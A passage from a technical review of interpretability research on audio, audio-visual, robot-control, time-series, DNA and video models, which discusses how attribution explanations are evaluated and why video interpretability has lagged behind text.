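ratio = I(answer, words) / [I(answer, words) + I(answer, style)]

I is normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two things are unrelated. For Qwen2-Audio the ratio is 0.234 / (0.234 + 0.006) = 0.98, so its answers depend almost entirely on the words. The ratio is 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Having many more sentences than styles inflates these numbers. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics, the ratios fell to 0.79 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.32 for Chroma and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order is the same, but Chroma no longer seems to depend mainly on the words. The researchers think Qwen2.5-Omni is sensitive to style because its training included producing speech. Chroma's did too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

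### When speech and text disagree

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a spoken sentence and a written sentence that contradicted each other. One said that closed stations are shown in normal font, and the other said that open stations are. The models then had to answer a question with two options, each matching one of the sentences.

Ultravox, a model built on Llama, chose the written version 56 to 66 percent of the time, whether the text or the speech came first. Qwen2-Audio chose the written version about 70 percent of the time when the text came last, but only about half the time when the speech came last. So part of Qwen2-Audio's apparent bias toward text is a bias toward whichever input came last.

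The researchers used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the heads and neurons that mattered most for each kind of input. These circuits were large, containing 20 percent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent in Ultravox. In Qwen2-Audio, replacing the text circuit's activations with averages raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 33 to 82 percent on sentences with changed adjectives. Across both models and four kinds of contradiction, the share was between 18 and 44 percent before the replacement and between 67 and 95 percent after.

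The spoken information clearly survives inside the model. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses it, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Removing one of two competing pieces of evidence would favour the other even without suppression.

Their repair copies the activations at the sound tokens from a late layer back into an earlier one. On average, this raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 30 to 46 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 41 to 48 percent in Ultravox. They treat 50 percent as the ideal balance, but random answers would also give 50 percent, so the shares alone can't show that the model now weighs both inputs.

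### When sound and picture disagree

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes both video and sound, on 250 unchanged clips and another 250 whose soundtracks had been replaced with unrelated ones. The model described what it saw and heard, and a second language model graded the descriptions. Its descriptions of the sounds scored 60 percent on the unchanged clips and 23 percent on the mismatched ones. When a video of a helicopter over a city was paired with the sound of a crying baby, the model reported hearing a "clear and distinct" helicopter.

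To find out whether the model still represented the real sounds, the researchers applied its last linear map, which normally scores the possible next words, to earlier activations at the sound tokens and noted the highest-scoring word. In the last few layers before the output, words such as "keyboard" and "horse" appeared, sometimes in Chinese. Graded against the true sounds, these words scored 61.4 percent. That score isn't directly comparable with the 23 percent for descriptions, because it measures whether the right sounds appear anywhere among the decoded words. It does show that these layers contain much of the information about the sounds.

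Attention to the video interferes with the model's descriptions of sounds in mismatched clips. When the researchers stopped the words of the description from attending to the video in late layers, the score for sounds on these clips rose by about half, close to its level on unchanged clips. On unchanged clips, blocking attention to the sound instead lowered the score by only about 10 percent, presumably because the model could guess the sounds from the picture.

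Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that focused on images. As evidence, they report that a related model without sound ranked 85 percent of the sound-related words among its top three choices. This figure probably overstates the bias, because the model without sound also received the description so far, which makes many next words easy to predict, and because half of the clips had matching sound and picture.

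In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about where sound and picture meet. They tested the same small model on multiple-choice questions and also found strong attention to video in the last layers, but it went to a few tokens with unusually large activations that attract attention whatever they contain. Blocking all attention from text to video and sound in the last five layers barely changed accuracy, which went from 42.2 to 42.5 percent. The useful information had already passed to the words of the question in the middle layers, much as in video language models without sound.

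These unusual tokens can explain misleading attention plots, but they don't easily explain why blocking attention improved the descriptions. The tasks may differ in how they use the clip. The model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, after evidence from the clip has reached the question's tokens, but it writes a description in many words and can attend to the clip again for each one. Selvakumar and colleagues also blocked attention in nine layers at a time, so their late interventions included layers before the last five.

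### Changing how a robot moves

Many robot controllers start from a language model that accepts images. Further training teaches it to turn camera pictures and an instruction into movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for concepts from the original language model that still influence the robot. They wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as

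output = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds. Each vector favours certain words, so the researchers could pick out groups of neurons associated with "slow", "fast" or "up". They then set the activations of one group to a constant.

In simulation, the "fast" neurons made an arm controlled by OpenVLA move 28 percent further on average than the "slow" neurons did. The researchers also tested a second controller, π0-FAST, on a real arm after training it on unlabelled recordings that varied in height and speed. In ten runs for each setting, the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference compared with no intervention. Random neurons also had little effect, so the meaning of the chosen neurons mattered.

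The speed test was indirect because the arm always carried out the unaltered model's movements while the researchers recorded what each altered version would have done. The height test changed the arm's actual movements. Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the model's normal movements already counted as high and fast.

### Does the robot follow its instruction?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the action modules of two newer controllers, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. These modules take the language model's activations and produce the movements. The researchers altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They used synonyms, broader words, opposite directions, objects absent from the scene, or no instruction at all. For each layer they estimated

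effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · ∂M/∂a

where a is the layer's activation and M is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If an activation differs by 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. This is attribution patching, which is much faster than copying activations one layer at a time.

Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest estimated effects in both models. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model depends little on which object the instruction names. The object's name may be unnecessary, because the data covers only ten tasks, both models had trained on them, and the scene often shows which task is intended.

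The estimates are trustworthy only for GR00T. Their correlation with the results of real activation patching was 0.95 for GR00T and 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

The instruction therefore influences the movement, at least in GR00T, but the robot may not be following it. The error measures how far each prediction is from the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly turned right when told to would appear as wrong as a confused one. Wulff and Cangelosi cite an earlier study which found that such controllers effectively use only vision after training on specific tasks. They argue that an instruction can change the internal computation without determining whether the task succeeds.

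### Which parts researchers examine

The studies of conflicting inputs and the robot steering experiments intervene mainly in the language model, but such work is only part of the research on sound. Besides the work on Whisper and HuBERT, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for age, gender and accent in models that compress audio. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) changes the pace of generated speech. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels features in a speech generator, though the same Gemini model wrote and graded the labels.

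Action modules have received much less attention. Wulff and Cangelosi know of only a handful of studies that look inside robot controllers. Their study examines the action module directly, but it measures how changes in the instruction affect each layer, not how the module plans a grasp or a path.

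## How can an explanation be checked, and do the checks work on every data type?

Many researchers check an explanation just by looking at it. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method, and 33 percent offered only examples that looked reasonable. In 58 percent, researchers measured some property of the explanations. User studies appeared in 22 percent, but fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers, involved experts in the field. The measurements often tested something other than faithfulness. In 73 papers, researchers measured only one property, often whether the explanation agreed with what people expected.

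A newer count gives a much lower figure for user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a test with people in only 128, or 0.7 percent. That is probably far too low, because they only examined papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and they did not search for "user study", the usual name for such a test. They argue that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7 percent. Neither count gives separate figures for each data type.

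Judging an explanation by eye is unreliable because a strange heatmap can come from a bad explanation method or from a bad model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures that don't need human judges. It sorts those in 362 publications into 41 groups and finds no agreement on which to use.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

A deletion test checks whether the inputs with the highest scores affect the model's output. The researcher removes the top-ranked input, records the model's probability for its original answer, removes the next input, and continues. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a benchmark for attribution methods, average the falls in probability:

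D = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

Here xₖ is the input after k removals, and k runs from 0 to L. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.3, the falls from the starting value are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and their mean, D, is 0.33. An insertion test restores inputs instead, starting with the top-ranked ones.

Removing almost anything can produce an input unlike the training data, so a large fall does not prove that the ranking is good. For one image classifier in M4, deleting pixels in random order gave a D of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.71 for integrated gradients. A fairer measure repeats the test with the lowest-ranked inputs first and subtracts the result. If the probability in the example then goes from 0.9 to 0.9 to 0.8, the second average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.30. By this measure, the random order scored 0.01, integrated gradients 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.42.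 Subtracting removes most of the fall that any deletion would cause, but it also changes which method scores highest.

These tests share a problem with the perturbation methods, since both can produce odd sentences, flat heart recordings and frozen clips. Deletion can also leave a normal sentence with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". In DNA, replacing many letters can create a new binding site by accident. Removing a diabetes code from a patient's history but leaving the insulin prescriptions creates a record that makes little medical sense.

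Nauta and colleagues describe several remedies. Researchers can retrain the model on inputs with parts missing, but then they are testing a different model. They can use a second network to fill the gap with realistic content, but the result depends on what that network generates. Even the shape of the gap can reveal the answer, since a bird-shaped hole still shows that there was a bird.

### Planting a known cause

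With synthetic data, a researcher can decide in advance what the model should use. The researcher chooses where to put the pattern that determines the label, trains a model, confirms that the model is accurate, and checks whether the attribution method finds the pattern. The Ismail benchmark for time series worked this way.

A model may need only part of a planted pattern, so *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs its datasets with models whose mechanism is already known. The same approach can test sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted known features in synthetic activations, and three of the four designs it tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features.

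Researchers can also test an explanation by adding a known effect to real data. Zhao and Ma added an artificial price effect to retail sales data, and the Shapley values for price had a correlation of 0.961 with that effect. However, they calculated these values on a simpler model trained to imitate the forecaster, and they tested only one effect, with no interactions.

Planted patterns are usually simpler than real ones. In text, a planted keyword tests whether a method can find one word, but not whether it can explain how "not" changes the meaning of "good". In random DNA, a given six-letter motif occurs by chance about once every 4,096 positions, so a method that highlights a copy nobody planted may be right that the model uses it. Synthetic video can show exactly where a ball moves, but one ball on a plain background doesn't test how a method handles scenery that reveals the action.

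### When the two checks disagree

An attribution method can do well on one class and badly on another, and deletion tests and checks against planted patterns can give different results for which class it explains better. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using series of 150 time steps. Each series contained a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend, hidden in noise at a random position. Within a dataset, the two classes had the same shape and differed in either strength (1 or 2) or length (30 or 60 steps), so there were eight datasets. Baer and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and explained them with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which scores time steps by hiding them.

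The scores located the planted pattern better for the stronger or longer class in seven of the eight datasets. The deletion test described above, which subtracted one order from the other, gave better results for the weaker or shorter class in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two measures within each class and dataset was only −0.18 to 0.29.

ResNet's results for waves of different strength show the reversal. Occlusion scored 0.68 for locating the strong wave and 0.31 for the weak one. When the deletion test used zeros as the replacement, occlusion scored 0.23 for the strong wave and 0.56 for the weak one.

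Baer and colleagues explain that one test checks whether the scores cover the planted pattern, while the other checks whether the model's output is sensitive to the highest-scoring points. A network may recognise a level shift from its edges alone, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight only the edges and miss most of the planted pattern.

This explanation is probably incomplete, because the reversal depends heavily on the network. Averaged over attribution methods and replacements, their detailed results for InceptionTime show that the deletion test favoured the stronger or longer class in five of the eight datasets, so most of the reversal comes from ResNet. One possible reason is that a series without its pattern belongs to neither class. If a network happens to assign such series to the strong class, deleting a pattern changes its prediction only when the pattern is weak.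 The deletion score would then partly reflect the network's default prediction. A benchmark that reports only an average over classes would hide this.

### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting with the last layer and moving towards the input. At each stage they compared the new explanation, a map of pixel importance, with the original, for example by the correlation between the two rankings of pixels. For a model that computes 2x₁ − x₂, the gradients are the weights themselves, 2 and −1, so new weights give new gradients. Yet some popular methods produced nearly the same map for a randomized network, as an edge detector would. According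 to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both this test and a related one that used models trained on random labels.

Passing a randomization check shows that an explanation depends on the weights, not that it is correct. A method can also fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out. For example, if a picture contains only a white digit on black, almost any map will show the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed in 2018, passed on these pictures.

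This test does not change the input, so it avoids the odd sentences, flat lines and frozen clips that deletion can produce, and it should transfer to other data types more easily. On text, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from integrated gradients looked arbitrary as soon as the first layer of a BERT classifier was scrambled. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a weather model that forecasts from two successive states of the atmosphere. Once all the weights were random, three of the four methods gave almost constant maps, and the fourth, plain gradients, kept only a negligible trace of structure.

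The problem with the digit could also occur in ordered data. Methods that multiply a gradient by the input value can reproduce a spike in a time series whatever the weights are. In a video with one moving person, even an untrained network may respond most where the picture changes. In DNA, a long run of one letter could stand out in the same way. A fair test needs several spikes, people or repeats, only one of which matters.

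*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders and found that trained and random networks often get similar label scores and similar reconstruction scores.

### Comparing with what people know

For text, researchers can ask people to mark the words that justify a label, then measure the overlap with the words the explanation scores highest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this overlap among the standard evaluations for text, along with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But the overlap measures plausibility to people rather than faithfulness to the model. If a model classifies reviews by the name of the director, a faithful explanation highlights the name and gets a low score because people wouldn't mark it.

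Video has the same problem when the reference is an outline of the person performing the action, as with the surfing clips. For time series, people can often name the important vital sign but not the exact hours when it mattered, so detailed references are rare. For DNA, the reference can be a laboratory experiment. A successful experiment supports both the model and the explanation, but a failed one doesn't show which of them was wrong.

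Models that read several data types need a further check. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap on the lungs and a highlight on "cough" both look sensible, even if the model ignored the X-ray. Agarwal proposes replacing one input with a neutral reference and measuring how the explanation for the other input changes. This would expose some shortcuts, but an all-zero X-ray, like a flat heart recording, is not a natural input.

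### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested attribution methods on three kinds of data. They started with silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as wings and a beak. Removing part j from the input x and running the model f again gives the part's true importance:

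gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The dataset's training images include birds with missing parts, so removing parts does not produce unfamiliar images. The time series version records the distance from the centre to each point on the bird's outline, which gives up to 1,251 values. Removing a wing from the picture then changes a stretch of the series. The tabular version uses three variables and lowers one at a time by a hundredth of its range. This framework takes the ground truth from the model's response, whereas the Ismail benchmark takes it from where the designer put the pattern.

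The score is the overlap between the true and the estimated shares of importance. If the true shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a method gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. These are the results for the methods tested on more than one kind of data:

| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines as time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
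| RISE, which averages over random masks | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |

Only LIME and Kernel SHAP appear in all three columns, and their order reverses for time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, but more than the data type changed between the tests. Kernel SHAP had to score whole regions of a silhouette but every point of a series, which is much harder. The plain gradient's near-perfect score on tables is unsurprising, because the check lowers a variable by a tiny step and measures the change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Even on the silhouettes, a second measure put LIME far ahead of the gradient, at 0.93 against 0.50, which is chance level.

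M4 compares explanation methods on nine image models and five language models, using up to five measures of faithfulness. The measures agreed only partly, and the strongest correlation between any two was about 0.6 in absolute value. When Li and colleagues combined them into one score, integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, on all five language models. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on three of the four image transformers. Bidirectional Explanations, a method designed for transformers, came first on all four image transformers but on only one language model. Integrated gradients also did well on text in *TextFocus* (2024), where it was the best overall of six methods on three classification tasks.

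Even among images, rankings of explanation methods change with the model and the dataset. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared rankings across convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer, and estimated their correlation at 0.21 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, 2024) found that results on one image dataset do not necessarily hold on another. A difference in results between text and time series may therefore come from the models or datasets that researchers chose.

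None of these benchmarks includes DNA or video, so a method's success on text or images is only a reason to try it on those data types. Anyone relying on an explanation has to repeat the checks on the model and data in question, and report results for each class as well as the average.

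## Why do text and time series dominate, and why has video lagged?

Researchers who study video models tend to explain the shortage of work on interpreting them in a sentence of their introductions. In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) blame the added dimension of time, which makes both the data and the models more complex. Joseph and colleagues give much the same reason in their study of physics in video models, but in their paper on the Prisma toolkit they blame the amount of computing required and a lack of software. These reasons are plausible, but none of the papers tests them. One way to test them is to ask what each predicts for the other data types and for still images, the most common data type in the count by Nauta and colleagues.

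### Can a person name the parts?

How easily people can name the parts of the data does not fully explain which types researchers study most. A word means something by itself, while a block of 16 by 16 pixels may be a patch of grey, so text and diagnosis codes should be studied more than time series, DNA and video. But time series came second only to text in the 2020 count, even though a single reading means little without its neighbours. Images are a stronger counterexample, because they are the most studied data of all and a pixel is less readable than a heart rate.

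How easily people can read a highlighted input probably doesn't explain why video has lagged, though it could explain the amount of work on images. A heatmap over a film is about as easy to look at as one over a photograph, so if ease of reading were what mattered, we would expect plenty of work on video too.

Hiley and colleagues raised a more technical version of this explanation in 2019. The perturbation method LIME can hide words in a text or entries in a table, but an image first has to be divided into regions, and the results depend on how that is done. They expected the same problem with video. Again, this alone doesn't explain why video has lagged, because images have the same problem and are still studied more than video.

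Readability also varies within a data type. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, point out that a cardiologist can see disease in an electrocardiogram, but nobody can identify a spoken digit from its waveform. They trained a network to distinguish female from male speakers using recordings of the word "nine", then explained its classification of one recording from each sex. Relevance scores over time were scattered across the peaks of the wave. Scoring frequencies instead made the explanation readable, because the scores were highest at the usual pitch for the speaker's sex (165 to 255 Hz for women and 90 to 155 Hz for men).

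Many of the time-series studies in the 2020 count used patient data, and only two concerned speech. Researchers may prefer signals that experts can read, or they could just as well be responding to hospitals' need for explanations. The count is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Turning a time series into symbols

If word-like units make text easier to explain, converting a time series into symbols should improve its explanations. Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EXCODER* on single heartbeats, current and voltage during welding, and vibrations from machine tools. They trained networks to replace each stretch of 25 time steps with one code from a fixed codebook, so that the series could be rebuilt from the codes. They also used SAX, an older method that averages each stretch and assigns the average to one of several levels. Classifiers then took these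 codes as input instead of the measurements.

Codes have one clear advantage over measurements such as heart rate, which have no value that means "unknown." Hahn and colleagues added an "unknown" code and substituted it for 10 or 15 percent of the others during training, so the classifier learned to recognize missing codes.

They evaluated the explanations in four ways, two of which allow a direct comparison between codes and measurements. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the scores from different attribution methods, where 1 means the scores have identical proportions. The deletion result is how much more the classifier's performance drops when the top-ranked parts are removed than when random parts are, so higher is better. The agreement columns below compare the same simple type of network on measurements and on one kind of learned code. The deletion columns give the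 best result from any model and method.

| Data | Agreement, measurements | Agreement, codes | Best deletion result, measurements | Best deletion result, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Welding | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Machine tools | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Methods mostly agreed with each other more on codes than on measurements, and on all three datasets the model with the highest agreement took codes as input. In the deletion test, codes did better only for machine tools, where every result was close to zero. That comparison is also rough, because deleted measurements were replaced with a fixed value such as zero and deleted codes with the "unknown" code.

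For welding and machine tools, the highest agreement came from SAX (0.88 and 0.89), whose symbols represent only an average level. Much of the gain may therefore come from having far fewer parts to disagree about. The experiment is also only a partial test of readability, because Hahn and colleagues did not ask any readers whether being able to look up the shape that a code stands for helped them. Having symbols also doesn't seem to be enough to attract research, since DNA consists entirely of symbols, has realistic replacements for each one, and still attracted less work than time series.

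### What an explanation costs

A researcher can check whether two parts of an input matter together by hiding both and rerunning the model. Testing every pair of n parts takes n(n − 1)/2 runs.

| Input | Parts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence of 20 words | 20 | 190 |
| DNA string | 101 | 5,050 |
| Picture of 224 × 224 pixels, in squares of 16 × 16 | 196 | 19,110 |
| 48 hourly readings of 10 vital signs | 480 | 114,960 |
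| Longest text GPT-2 accepts | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, in blocks of 2 × 16 × 16 | 1,568 | 1,228,528 |

At a hundredth of a second per run, the sentence would take two seconds and the clip almost three and a half hours. A real video model would take longer per run. The clip also needs more storage. If each token has 1,024 activations and each activation takes two bytes, storing one layer's activations takes about 3.2 megabytes for the clip (1,568 × 1,024 × 2 bytes) and 41 kilobytes for the sentence.

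Hardly anyone tests every pair, so the obstacle is smaller than these figures make it look. A gradient takes one backward pass however many parts there are. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list the usual settings of the sampling methods for images: 1,000 runs for LIME, 4,000 or 8,000 for RISE, and 2,048 plus the number of parts for Kernel SHAP. Video generally needs more runs, but researchers can reduce the number by grouping pixels into larger regions, though every pixel in a region then gets the same score. Another method from Gaya-Morey and colleagues perturbs places and moments separately. The clip in the table would then have 196 places and 8 moments, which makes 204 parts and 20,706 pairs. Its explanations get worse when the picture changes a lot over time.

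Text can also take a lot of compute. A full-length GPT-2 input has nearly half as many token pairs as the clip. Language researchers use less compute by working on short sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, but video has no equally short equivalent, since even two frames make 196 tokens.

Researchers first explained video models with methods that need little computation, which is the best evidence that computing demands contributed to video's lag. *REVEX* lists 12 studies of explanations for video from 2015 to 2024. The seven from before 2020 all rely on gradients, relevance propagation or activations, which need only a few passes through the network. The three that repeatedly hide parts of the clip, and so need many passes, date from 2021 or later, although LIME had done this for images since 2016.

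The resources needed to study a type of data are a poor general explanation of how much research it attracts. Images have more parts than sentences but have attracted more work. DNA sequences have received less attention than hospital records, although testing them takes fewer resources. Many time-series transformers are much smaller than language models, yet the most detailed circuit traced so far is in a language model.

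By 2026, individuals could afford to do interpretability research on video models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* has a single author, who trained an autoencoder on 3,000 clips of 64 frames. At 8,192 tokens per clip, one pass through the data covered 24.6 million tokens. Storing one layer's activations for these tokens at two bytes a number would take about 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A linear classifier built on the autoencoder's features scored 0.751 at detecting whether an object changed state, compared with 0.702 for one built on the original activations and 0.5 for guessing. The two classifiers were trained differently, so the gain may not come from the features.

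Naming the features was harder. The author examined the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change, watching five clips for each. Five features showed a recurring pattern, such as a hand shifting its grip on an object, and the other five were ambiguous. So video's poor readability does make it harder to explain, even if it doesn't determine how many people work on the problem.

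### Software and open models

Shickel and Rashidi listed the software available in 2020. Two of the packages, exBERT and AllenNLP Interpret, were made for language. The rest were general, with none made for time series, DNA or video. A lack of specialised software therefore doesn't seem to explain why video lagged behind time series, which had none either.

More language tools have appeared since then. Besides TransformerLens, Joseph and colleagues list NNsight for intervening on models, CircuitsVis for displaying results, SAELens for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, and several public collections of trained autoencoders.

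Software for time series has grown more slowly. Peter and colleagues searched GitHub in December 2025 and found 750 entries. After they removed duplicates, little-used projects and packages that did not support time series or lacked basic features, six packages remained. An earlier survey had found only one in 2022. The six packages offer 51 explanation methods and 52 measures for evaluating explanations, but only 16 of the methods and two of the measures were designed for time series. Only one method can score frequencies. The most popular package, Quantus, includes 26 methods, none of them designed for time series.

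These packages can also give different results for the same method. Peter and colleagues trained a network to recognise a heart conduction disorder from electrocardiograms and ran integrated gradients in two packages, with the same all-zero baseline and number of steps. Across 443 recordings, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. Only one package highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists look for. Four other methods gave identical results in both packages, so the problem may be limited to integrated gradients. It is still serious, because integrated gradients is among the most widely used methods for time series, and readers can rarely see whether a published result depends on the choice of software.

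Researchers can use Prisma for video, but it came without trained autoencoders for video models, so Li and colleagues and others trained their own. These projects still needed access to the models' weights, because researchers can write missing software but cannot patch or probe a model without access to its activations. Open models therefore seem more necessary than specialised software, which mostly makes the work faster.

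Open models are not enough, however. Anyone can download Chronos, whose smallest version has only 8 million parameters, but researchers have studied its internals far less than those of GPT-2.

### Who needs the explanation?

Different people want explanations of time series and of text. Shickel and Rashidi begin with healthcare and say clinicians need to understand how a model reaches potentially life-or-death decisions. Peter and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They read it as requiring that users can interpret the output. They also acknowledge grants from the German federal research ministry, Hesse's digital ministry and the German Research Foundation.

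This is weak evidence for a legal or financial cause. The Act dates from 2024, so it can't explain a lead that time series already had in 2020. Its duties depend on how a system is used, not on the type of data, so they also apply to video systems with high-risk uses. The grants show that public money reaches this research, but not that governments spend more on explaining time series than on explaining video.

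The counts from healthcare are better evidence. When Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues looked only at explanations tested with users in medicine, text was less common than both time series and video. Text is as easy to read in medicine as in other fields, and video takes no less computation to process, so the change in order more likely comes from the data clinicians use, such as monitor readings and recordings of rehabilitation exercises.

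For text, much of the demand comes from AI laboratories, which use interpretability to check their own language models before release. This would explain why work on circuits and features concentrates on language models, even though smaller time-series models would take fewer resources to analyse. The laboratories have also published many of the tools, including the autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma 3, so demand and tools are not separate causes here.

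The same is starting to happen with video. Four of the physics study's eight authors worked at Meta, which also published V-JEPA 2, the main model they examined. The team hopes video models that infer physical structure could help scientists study climate or fluids where good simulators are lacking. Wulff and Cangelosi, who study robot controllers, cite work from a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision at CVPR, one of the largest computer vision conferences. The workshop is modest evidence of demand, but it gives people who work on video models a place to present.

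### Did the count miss video?

Shickel and Rashidi's review of sequence models includes convolutional networks, which are the subject of its one video paper and several of its papers on DNA and time series. The fact that video models before 2020 were mostly convolutional therefore doesn't explain why the review has so little on video. Shickel and Rashidi also missed Bargal and colleagues' work on explaining recurrent video models, which fitted the review's subject exactly.

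A more likely reason is how these reviews divided up the subject. They left out images because other reviews had covered them, and focused on text, time series and other ordered data. Video consists of images in order, so both kinds of review could easily leave it out.

*REVEX*, by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, makes the undercount of video studies look larger than Hiley and colleagues' survey did. It lists three more studies from before 2020: saliency maps for a video network in 2015, a relevance method in 2018, and a second method from the makers of Saliency Tubes in 2019. Adding them to the broadest count, which includes papers that only illustrate a new network's filters, gives video 13 studies, the same as discrete sequences, although an equally thorough search would surely have found more of those too. Even specialists' lists have gaps, and *REVEX* omits the 2021 method that smooths masks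 by frequency.

Whether video is neglected also depends on how much video research there is. Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, used keywords to label the abstracts of 26,104 papers from three large conferences between 2023 and 2025. Work on understanding video rose steadily from a low base. Among papers that combine vision and language, only 1.0 to 1.3 percent each year concerned captioning videos or answering questions about them. The 2 percent that Nauta and colleagues reported for video explanations is not small by comparison. The comparison is rough, because it compares recent papers on one group of tasks with explanation papers from before 2021. It also conflicts with Hiley and colleagues' impression in 2019 that video research was quickly catching up with image research while explanations were not.

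Lin attributes the small share of these video tasks to the cost of computing and data. If that is right, cost limits video research as a whole, and video models are explained less often partly because researchers build fewer of them.

Newer video work can also be undercounted because some papers fit more than one category. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) examines what video-language models encode about whether they have the evidence they need. A reviewer could file it under video, language or models that combine data types. Studies of robot controllers that take camera images are similarly hard to classify. A count that gives each paper a single label could therefore show little growth in video research even if it had grown substantially.

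### What the recent growth implies

At least ten studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the internals of video encoders or video language models, covering topics such as physics, attention heads and how information flows from frames to words. Nobody has counted such work systematically, so the rate of growth is unknown. There is still far more work on text. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language, while only a handful exist for video.

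Studies of video models have grown in number even though blocks of pixels are no easier to name than before, which weakens the explanation that video lagged because its inputs are hard to read. Readable words may still have helped, because four of the ten studies concern models that answer in language, where researchers can follow information from the frames to particular words in the question and the answer.

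The release of good open models may have set off this growth, since many studies use the same few models, particularly V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE or its successor. Chereddy used another published design, ViViT. Falling computing costs could also have contributed, but they alone would not lead so many researchers to the same models. Cost still seems to matter, because researchers limit their clips. Kim and colleagues, for example, gave their main model eight frames.

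The effect of demand is harder to separate from the effect of open models, since companies tend to release models in areas they care about and then employ some of the people who study them. Timing doesn't help much, because the releases and the interest came at the same time. Better counting can explain part of the earlier shortage of studies, but it can't explain the new ones.

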